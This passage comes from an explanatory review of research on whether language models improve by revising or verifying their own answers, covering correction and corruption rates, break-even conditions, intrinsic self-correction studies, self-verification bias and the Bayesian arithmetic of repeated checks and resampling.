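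They also tested the claim that the starting point doesn't matter. They gave Llama 3 8B sets of initial answers with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them right, and accuracy moved to the same final value each time. In another test, they stopped revising an answer as soon as it was right, which sets γ to zero. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − p₀), which approaches 100%, and the measured curve again followed it. Reflexion had this advantage when it checked its answers against the reference answers.

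The limit that Yang and colleagues call an upper bound is one only for a model that starts below it. In their example of failure, which used the prompt "Are you sure?" with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, accuracy started above the limit and fell towards it. A prompt that makes the model doubt itself raises the corruption rate and so lowers the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit, which is sensible if the forecast from one round is reliable.

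### When the rates change

That forecast can fail badly if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the model can never answer 200 of the 1,000 questions in the first example because it lacks the knowledge. On the other 800, it starts with 600 right, corrects 80% of its wrong answers and corrupts 5% of its right ones. In the first round it corrects 160 of its 400 wrong answers, so the overall correction rate is 40% and accuracy rises to 73%, as before.

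In the second round, however, most of the remaining errors are on questions that the model can't answer. It corrects only 56 of the 270 errors, so the correction rate drops to 21%. Accuracy reaches 75.0%, not the predicted 80.2%, and its limit is 75.3%, not 88.9%. One round of measurements could not have distinguished this model from the first.

Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of drift and found that both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds, but they show this only for Llama 3 8B. Their experiment with different starting accuracies doesn't rule out drift in the overall rates. If each question has its own constant rates, accuracy on that question approaches the same limit from any starting point. Overall accuracy then also approaches the same limit, even though the overall rates change between rounds.

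One remedy is to estimate the rates separately for each question. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains small neural networks to predict, from the question alone, the chances that the model's first answer is correct and that a revision will correct or corrupt it. The system revises only where the predicted starting accuracy is below the break-even value plus a margin for errors in the theory. In tests with three models and five benchmarks, the full system, which also chooses when to stop, outperformed the other revision and voting methods tested. However, a positive margin weakens the protection against harmful revisions, because it makes the system revise more answers, including some for which the formula predicts a loss.

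The formula also assumes that a revision depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how the model arrived at it. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model saw only its latest answer, with no direct memory of earlier rounds. Their results don't cover the many real loops that keep such a memory, including Self-Refine, or chatbots, which normally have the whole conversation in view. A model that has already defended an answer twice might be less likely to drop it, or might start to drop every answer after repeated doubts.

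Even without memory, some wrong answers may be easier to fix than others. A proof with one slip in the last line is closer to being right than a proof of the wrong theorem. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) treats every possible solution as a separate state, instead of using just two states, right and wrong. It proves that repeated revision still approaches a single limit if enough rounds erase the influence of the starting solution. A model that always kept whichever of two answers it gave first would violate this condition, and its final accuracy would depend on that first answer.

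### Rates belong to a procedure and a set of tasks

Reitich's experiments show why a model's correction and corruption rates can't be measured once and looked up later. In one, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. The same calculations apply, although this isn't self-correction.

When Llama 3.2 saw solutions by Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, a corruption rate of 27%, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw solutions by Llama 3.2, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, a corruption rate of 6%, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. The quality of the supplied solutions had a large effect on both the correction and corruption rates, so these rates don't measure how good either model is at revising in general.

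Small changes in the input can also shift the rates. In another test, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems and Qwen 2.5 chose one. With the original answer listed first, Qwen's choice corrected about 26% of the wrong originals and corrupted about 2% of the right ones. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, the correction rate rose to 35% and the corruption rate to 8%. Qwen strongly favoured the first answer on the list, so the low corruption rate had come partly from the position of the original answer.

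Extra help can also do harm. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also included help written by Mistral. The experiment included only working programs, so it can't show whether the help would have led Llama to repair more programs that had failed their tests.

Reitich then tested whether measured rates can at least predict results on new problems. They did for arithmetic problems of the same kind and in the same proportions. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, the forecasts of overall accuracy were off by less than one percentage point on average. But the rates differed between simple problems and those with many nested operations. When all the new problems had the same level of nesting, forecasts from the overall rates were off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates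 for each level cut the error to 3.8 points.

Separate rates require a way to sort problems in advance. Reitich could do this for generated arithmetic because the program that wrote each problem recorded its level of nesting. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, six simple features, such as the number of words or sentences, hardly separated the problems that revision helped from those it harmed. The number of sentences worked best, but Reitich picked it after comparing all six features on the same data, so it may not work elsewhere.

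The final test chained different steps together. Mistral first solved a problem alone, then solved it again with Llama's solution in view, and then Qwen checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. If only the correctness of the current answer matters, multiplying the rates for the two later steps should give the rates for the whole chain. This worked fairly well on the problems used to measure the rates, with no probability off by more than 0.13. On new problems, a single set of chained rates for all problem types overestimated final accuracy by 12 points for pairs of linear equations and by 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced these errors to two and six points. Most of the error on the equations therefore came from mixing different kinds of problem, rather than from assuming that only the current answer's correctness matters.

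All of this depends on recording which answers changed, but many published tests give only the totals. Reitich uses a GPT-4 result by Huang and colleagues, in which revision lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. The model could have made eight right answers wrong and corrected none of its nine errors, made 17 wrong and corrected all nine, or done anything in between.

### Revision as feedback control

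Some researchers describe revision in terms from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Engineers call the heated room the plant, the thermometer the sensor and the switch the controller. In a revision loop, the plant is the model that writes the answers, the sensor is whatever detects errors, and the controller determines what the model is told. The target is a correct answer, but often nothing in the loop can measure correctness directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature.

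In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026), Liu and Meng described self-correction as a loop in which one model is both the controller and the system being controlled. Under their rule, the model should revise only when it meets the break-even condition, c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀). They tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of yes-or-no questions. Only three models avoided losing accuracy: OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 lost accuracy, which fits the condition, since a strong model has few errors to correct and many right answers that it could get wrong by revising.

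The best evidence in Liu and Meng's study comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. When they used a "verify first" prompt with GPT-4o-mini, the corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can cause a loss of at most two points in one round, so the 6.2-point loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made little difference to models that already corrupted almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini's gain was small, and Liu and Meng suggest that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

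They also report that a corruption rate of 0.5% cleanly separated the models that revision hurt from those it didn't. This can't be a general threshold, because the break-even corruption rate depends on the model's starting accuracy and its correction rate. With a correction rate of 10%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy breaks even at a corruption rate of 0.5%, but one that starts at 60% breaks even at 6.7%. In the test described earlier, Self-Refine was able to gain eight points despite corrupting 4.5% of the right answers because the models had started at 42%.

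Control engineering also suggests ways to limit the damage. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a verifier grounded in something other than the draft gives the loop a more reliable signal, but that the system still has to locate the error, choose between versions and go back when a revision makes things worse. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built a loop with these parts. Its sensor combines three signals into a severity score between 0 and 1:

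- disagreement among five sampled answers, with a weight of 0.40
- the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, subtracted from 1, with a weight of 0.35
- whether the model finds a step that does not follow from the one before, with a weight of 0.25

In one of their examples, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price, and the model adds these to get a total discount of 35%. Three of the five samples agree, so disagreement is 0.4. The model's confidence in the faulty step is 35 out of 100, so its uncertainty is 0.65. The step fails the logic check, which counts as 1. The score is 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.64, above the threshold of 0.3 for a correction. The controller then prompts the model to apply the second discount to the reduced price, and the model multiplies 0.80 by 0.85 to get 0.68, which gives the correct discount of 32%.

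CyberCorrect's loop stops when the score hardly changes between rounds, and it returns to the earlier version if the score rises by more than 0.1. If the answer switches back and forth, the loop picks the version with the lowest score. On 440 problems, GPT-4 scored 58.4% without correction, 73.6% with Chain-of-Verification and 79.8% with CyberCorrect. CyberCorrect scored 77.1% when it couldn't return to an earlier version.

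Wu and colleagues also report that CyberCorrect reduced overshoot, meaning corrections that make an answer worse, by 41% compared with Chain-of-Verification. But they count an overshoot whenever the severity score rises, whether or not a right answer has become wrong, and CyberCorrect uses that same score to decide when to go back. The one-round equation gives a more direct measure. CyberCorrect corrected 68.7% of the wrong answers, which by itself would have raised accuracy from 58.4% to 87.0%. Accuracy actually rose to 79.8%, so CyberCorrect must have spoiled right answers on about 7% of the problems. The same calculation gives about 9% for Chain-of-Verification, so on these figures CyberCorrect spoiled about a fifth fewer right answers.

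## What happens when models recheck answers without new information

Self-correction is called intrinsic when a model revises an answer using only the question and its own earlier output. The model has no test results, search engine or answer key, so any improvement must come from knowledge or reasoning it failed to use the first time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the large gains early papers had reported from self-correction disappeared when the model had no outside help. They tested GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. GPT-4 answered each problem, reviewed its answer and answered again. After one round of review, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183, which is the fall Reitich analysed. After a second round, it fell to 178.

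In another run, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, and GPT-4 got 195 answers right. Stopping there protected right answers from revision, and it also made a request to revise a reliable sign that the current answer was wrong.

Learning that an answer is wrong is especially valuable on multiple-choice questions because it rules out an option. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answer key. Guessing among the remaining options after each rejection would have raised it to about 88% in two rounds. Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of rechecking.

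### Hidden help in the early results

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many positive results relied on help that a real user couldn't provide or wouldn't need. Some studies used the answer key to decide which answers to revise. RCI, a method published by Kim and colleagues in 2023, revised only wrong answers, and Reflexion did the same in its test on Wikipedia questions.

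Other studies used a weak first prompt. In research on removing harmful content, for example, the first prompt often didn't ask for harmless text but the revision prompt did, so the model was following a new instruction rather than correcting a mistake.

Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised the score from 44% to 67% on a writing task in which the text had to include certain words. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

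Revision also uses several model calls, so it should be compared with methods that use the same number. Huang and colleagues found that a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing names in the Chain-of-Verification tests. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, but they could not produce such feedback themselves.

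### Results from 29 open models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, Nokia Bell Labs, September 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 29 open-weight models but no commercial frontier models. Each model answered a question, then received the question and its answer with an instruction to check the answer.

Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Many of the losses were small, and 12 of the 20 on BoolQ were under one percentage point.

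Zhang also counted how many answers changed in each direction. These are some of the results:

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
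| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but the smaller one changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1, as the break-even condition predicts given their very different starting accuracies.

The large gains on GSM8K probably overstate how well the models correct their reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17%, far below what it achieves when it writes out its working, so the second pass may have given it another chance to do the sum or to present the answer in the required form. The biggest losses may also be overstated. Devstral 2, a programming model, fell from 91% to 30% on BoolQ, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Part of that fall may come from unusable answers, which Zhang counted as wrong.

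The Corr2Cause scores have another weakness. Three models started at exactly 84.77%, and two of them stayed there after revision. They were probably giving the same answer to every question, yet few models in the study scored higher.

### Predicting when revision will help

MarkovScale decides from the question alone whether to revise. Zhang instead trained small classifiers, called gates, that examine the first answer before any revision. The gates use features such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and whether it has the required format. They learn from past questions where revision is known to have helped or harmed.

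Predicting whether a revision will help is harder than predicting whether an answer is wrong. A model may assign low confidence to an answer and still be unable to produce a better one, in which case revising takes time without improving the answer.

The best result was for Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, which scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the gate filtered the revisions. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected wrong answers and 106 that made correct answers wrong. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder 30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate its score stayed at 56.1%.

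A gate is useful only if it beats both keeping every first answer and revising every answer. Zhang's gates did so in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also tried choosing among the three policies for each model and task. In 10 of 82 cases, the chosen policy still scored below the first answers.

Zhang calls even the good results exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions it had not seen in training.

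### When a wrong answer becomes another wrong answer

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1, on mathematics and science questions and looked at the answers they changed. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Eight combinations used debates between copies of a model. In the other six, which used self-correction, the range was 65% to 89%.

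Nilayam and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model can detect an error but can't correct it. However, they count every changed answer as a detection, so a model that detected no error, but solved the problem again and got a different answer, would look the same in their data.

They also predict that extra rounds or extra agents can't raise accuracy as long as most changes end in wrong answers. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. In one of their debates, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in wrong answers, yet its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 8.5 points. They suggest majority voting among the agents produced this gain.

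Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes affected an answer that had been right. Zhang found corruption rates as high as 19%, but those are shares of the answers that started right, while the 2% is a share of the answers that changed. Llama 3.1 8B changed 44 of its 230 right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones, or 19%. It also changed between 381 and 1,089 wrong answers, so those 44 made up only 4% to 10% of its changes.

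The type of question also matters. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer can only change to the right one, so the total number of changes includes none from one wrong answer to another. When Llama 3.1 70B revised its BoolQ answers, 57% of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The studies also used different models and prompts. Zhang's standard instruction was not to change an answer unless the question contradicted it, while Nilayam and colleagues followed the review procedure of Huang and colleagues.

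Even so, the 2% figure can't be right for every run. GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and about a third of the new answers were right. That alone would have raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, but it fell by two points, so about 9% of all its answers, or over 40% of the changes, must have gone from right to wrong. Even if unreadable answers caused the whole fall in accuracy, about a third of the changes would have been from right to wrong. The corruption rate for this run was therefore between 11% and 14%, well within the range that Zhang found.

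### Tasks on which a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) expected that whether self-correction helps would depend on the task. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and chose some tasks where checking is easy.

The clearest case is SAT, a computer science problem. The model receives a logical formula made of many short conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one is easy because the model only has to go through the conditions one at a time.

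All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems.

Results were more mixed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11% to 13.5%, gaining 11 points by correcting wrong answers but losing 8.5 by abandoning about three-quarters of its right ones. With scores this low on multiple-choice questions, many of the right answers were probably guesses, and revision may have replaced one set of guesses with another.

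Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each type of task in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, for how easily an answer could be checked and how much reasoning it required. Gains from revision correlated with checkability at 0.65 and with reasoning at 0.54. Models gained little or nothing on tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films.

Revising its clues made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it very likely wasn't judging whether that clue was good.

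Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with several independent attempts that used the same total computation. Some of the gains may therefore come from extra computation, which any second attempt would provide. This is less likely to explain the SAT results, because a model that was just answering again would have changed more right answers to wrong ones.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports improvement in newer models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, started with high accuracy and still gained from revision. The gains shrank as the chains of corrections grew longer, as the arithmetic of repeated revision would suggest. Some of the methods tested search the web, so the overall results don't isolate what a model can do alone.

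### Finding an error and fixing it

One proposed explanation for why models so often fail to correct themselves is that they can't find their errors. Li divides self-correction into three abilities: noticing that an answer contains an error, locating the error and producing a correct solution. A model that lacks any of these will fail, and researchers can't tell from the final score which one it lacks.

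*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. When asked to identify the mistake in a chain of reasoning steps, GPT-4 did best of the five models tested but was right only 53% of the time. Models could often correct an error when told where it was.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that the way models write their reasoning is part of the problem. In their method, the model writes one step at a time, and each step makes a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer is wrong, the procedure continues as follows:

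1. The model reads the numbered steps and names the first faulty one.
2. The system deletes that step and everything after it.
3. The model continues from the last remaining step.

To test the effect of the numbered steps, Samanta and colleagues joined the same text into one continuous passage and asked the model to quote the faulty part. They used eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters and identified the wrong solutions with an answer key. Models corrected 34% more of these solutions when the steps were separate. They also cut the text before the first error more often, in 36% to 90% of cases depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% for the continuous passage.

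Restarting from text without errors led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from text that still contained one. That ratio may exaggerate the benefit of locating errors, since errors in easy problems are easier both to find and to fix. Three Claude models judged where the first error lay, with no definitive record to check them against, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

When the models had to decide for themselves which solutions were wrong, the method corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it raises a model's accuracy if that accuracy starts below about 73%. Samanta and colleagues say the remaining bottleneck is deciding whether an answer is wrong. The models flagged 76% of the wrong answers, but also a quarter of the right ones.

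This judgment got worse in later rounds, when models recognised fewer and fewer of the right answers still in the loop. Selection probably explains part of the decline. Many right answers reach later rounds because the model has already rejected an answer to the same question, so they tend to belong to questions it judges badly.

### Errors in a model's own text

Another explanation is that models can recognise an error but overlook it in text that they treat as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and the planted error was the claim that the answer is 3. The model corrected the claim when it came from the user but let it stand in its own reply.

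Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20 / 0.80, or 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the error was identical in both places.

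Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text, and from 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

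*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models made to continue from reasoning with a planted error repaired it in 27% of cases without being asked to. These repairs happened while the models were still writing, so they show little about how well the models would review a finished answer.

Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) argue in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that the role attached to a text decides whether a model corrects it. Chat software labels each passage as coming from the user, the model, a tool or some other source. Chen and colleagues changed only the label on a wrong claim, from the model's own thought to a user message, a tool's response or a stored memory. They tested 13 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. The share of cases in which the model openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

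They conclude that the failure comes from the chat format rather than a lack of ability. But they measure only explicit correction. A model might silently ignore a wrong claim in its own reasoning and still reach the right answer, and they would count that as a failure.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a method for correcting a model's reasoning. The same instruction redirected the reasoning when sent as a new user message, but did so unreliably when inserted into the model's own text. The method uses a small gate, with 66,000 parameters, to select which answers to correct.

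The revised version of *The Self-Correction Illusion* treats the role as primary and the word "Wait" as incidental, but Tsui's measurements count against that ranking. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when the error was in the user's message and when it was in their own reply. Shifting the activity towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more errors, which supports the importance of the role. Adding "Wait" also led to many more corrections but hardly moved the activity in that direction, so the role and the word seem to work largely independently.

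### Pressure from the prompt

A model can take a request to check its answer as a sign that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggested similarly in 2023 that if the first prompt was good, the first answer is already the model's best response, and a further instruction can only move the model away from it.

Zhang tested the effect of wording with 11 models on BoolQ, holding each model's first answers fixed and varying the instruction that followed. One instruction was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer (one mildly, one forcefully), and two encouraged it to switch (again, one mildly and one forcefully). The forceful instruction to switch added more corruptions (right answers changed to wrong ones) than corrections, as this explanation predicts.

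However, all five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. This suggests that pressure to change the answer is not the whole problem, since even an instruction to keep the answer lowered accuracy more than the neutral one did. The result might also be specific to BoolQ, where most models already scored above 80%.

No wording of the recheck prompt seems to be best for every task. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" lowered Llama 2's score on GSM8K from 62% to 58% in one round. A prompt that began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect" lowered it to 43.5%. On CommonsenseQA, the first prompt lowered the score more, from 64% to 24%, compared with 37.5% for the second.

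### Which explanations fit together

The blind spot and pressure from the prompt can coexist because they cause different failures. The blind spot makes a model leave errors in place, which lowers the correction rate, while pressure makes it abandon correct answers, which raises the corruption rate. A model could overlook a mistake while writing and then abandon a correct answer when asked to check.

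The blind spot and the chat role are largely the same explanation. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the error and labelled it as the model's own, so the models were responding to the label and its position in the conversation. The results don't show that models recognise text they wrote themselves.

In an earlier paper, *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of the weaker Llama 2 70B's wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems, but only 8.0% of its own. GPT-4's errors were probably on harder problems, which would make them harder to fix whoever had written them, so the gap may not show that models are especially bad at correcting their own work.

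The claim by Chen and colleagues that models don't lack ability is hard to reconcile with the evidence on finding errors. Tsui also moved errors that models had made naturally into the user's message, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to see the rest. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the large effects in the role experiments are a poor guide to how much relabelling would help in practice.

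The main results of both role experiments also come from tests on wrong claims. They show that a new label makes models more likely to object, which is useful only if the models don't object equally often to correct claims. Before relabelling is used as a remedy, the same test has to be run on correct answers to compare the correction rate with the corruption rate.

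## How much evidence another check supplies

A verifier that accepts or rejects every answer provides no evidence about which answers are right. Acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines those two acceptance rates with the prior probability that the answer is right to give the probability that an accepted answer is right.

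### One pass and three passes

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. The prior odds are 7 to 3, so the posterior odds are 14 to 3, a probability of about 82%. Of 1,000 such answers, the verifier passes 630 of the 700 right ones and 135 of the 300 wrong ones, so 630 of the 765 that pass are right, which is also about 82%.

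A rejection by this verifier is stronger evidence than a pass. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, which lowers the probability from 70% to 30%.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that the likelihood ratios of several checks multiply if the checks' errors are independent. Three passes would then have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and raise the probability that the answer is right to 95%. Six passes would raise it above 99%, though only 53% of right answers would pass all six checks. Independence is a demanding condition. A wrong answer that passed the first check must be no more likely to pass the second than a wrong answer that failed the first, and the same must hold for right answers.

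If the second and third checks repeat the first, every answer that passed once will pass again, whether it is right or wrong. The extra passes have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the answer is right stays at 82%. Someone who counted the checks as independent would be 95% confident in answers that are right 82% of the time.

Most real checks fall in between. The value of a second check depends on how often it passes right and wrong answers that have already passed the first. If it passes 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 82% to 84%.

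### Resampling until the verifier accepts

Instead of checking one answer several times, a system can keep drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. With the same verifier, the limit on accuracy is also 82%. Each draw has a 63% chance of being right and accepted, a 13.5% chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 23.5% chance of being rejected. A rejection leads to another draw with the same chances, so the accepted answer is right with probability 63 / 76.5, or 82%.

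Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N draws:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that a draw is right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. In the example, this gives 63% for one draw, 78% for two and 81% for three. With one draw, the verifier lowers the score from the 70% the model would get alone, because it rejects some right answers and the model has no second attempt. Iyengar found this effect in data from an agent that repairs software. When the agent had one attempt, filtering its repairs through a language-model verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

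In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the limit to challenge the idea that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its programs passed a set of tests. They used the ordinary tests for a set of Python problems as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the ordinary tests. Some models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any amount of resampling, because their limit lay below it.

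They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program that passes carries a penalty. It was often below ten, even when they ignored the computation used. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

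The 82% limit assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every question. Suppose instead that it always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the other 300 wrong. A pass on the first answer still raises the probability that it is correct to 82%. But resampling until an answer passes brings accuracy back to 70%, because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 300 questions. It would be better to look the answer up after the first rejection.

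### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of verification for 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. In the example, the gain is 82% minus 70%, or about 12 points.

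Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of other models in their family, such as a larger version of the same model, and most from verifying those of models in a different family. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. When the two models came from different families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose.

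The self-verification gain was close to zero for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases don't prove that a real check followed, but the explanation is plausible, since a further check would mostly repeat the earlier one.

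The advantage of a verifier from a different family may be smaller than these results suggest, because verifier gain depends heavily on the solver's accuracy. With the same two pass rates, the verifier in the example would add 16 points to a solver that starts at 30% but only 2 points to one that starts at 95%. A strong model has few errors to filter out when it verifies itself, but more when it verifies other families, because many of those solvers are weaker.

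Measuring how often verifiers accept wrong answers avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. This comparison also has a weakness, because a strong model's errors may be harder for any verifier to spot.

### Do models favour their own errors?

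There is good evidence that strong models' errors are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 solvers with 15 verifiers and found that weak solvers often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject. Fixed tests also miss more of strong models' errors. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the ordinary tests for a set of programming problems, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when they come from weak models. The two findings are compatible because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that even if only a small share pass, they can outnumber its right ones.

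*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics step by step, shows why the two explanations are easy to confuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. Without GPT-5's result for comparison, Gemini's would look like favouritism towards its own work.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Six small open models each judged wrong answers that all six had given to questions about medical images, such as X-rays. Each check took place in a new conversation, and the verifier was not told which model had written the answer. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each solver's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier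 had produced it. If a model would accept half of another model's comparable errors, it would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

This probably happens because the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Hiding the answer therefore did little to make the second judgment independent of the first.

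A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies the smallest visible feature that would decide between them, such as which lung a shadow is in. A fresh copy of the model then checks only that feature, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determines whether the observation supports the original answer.

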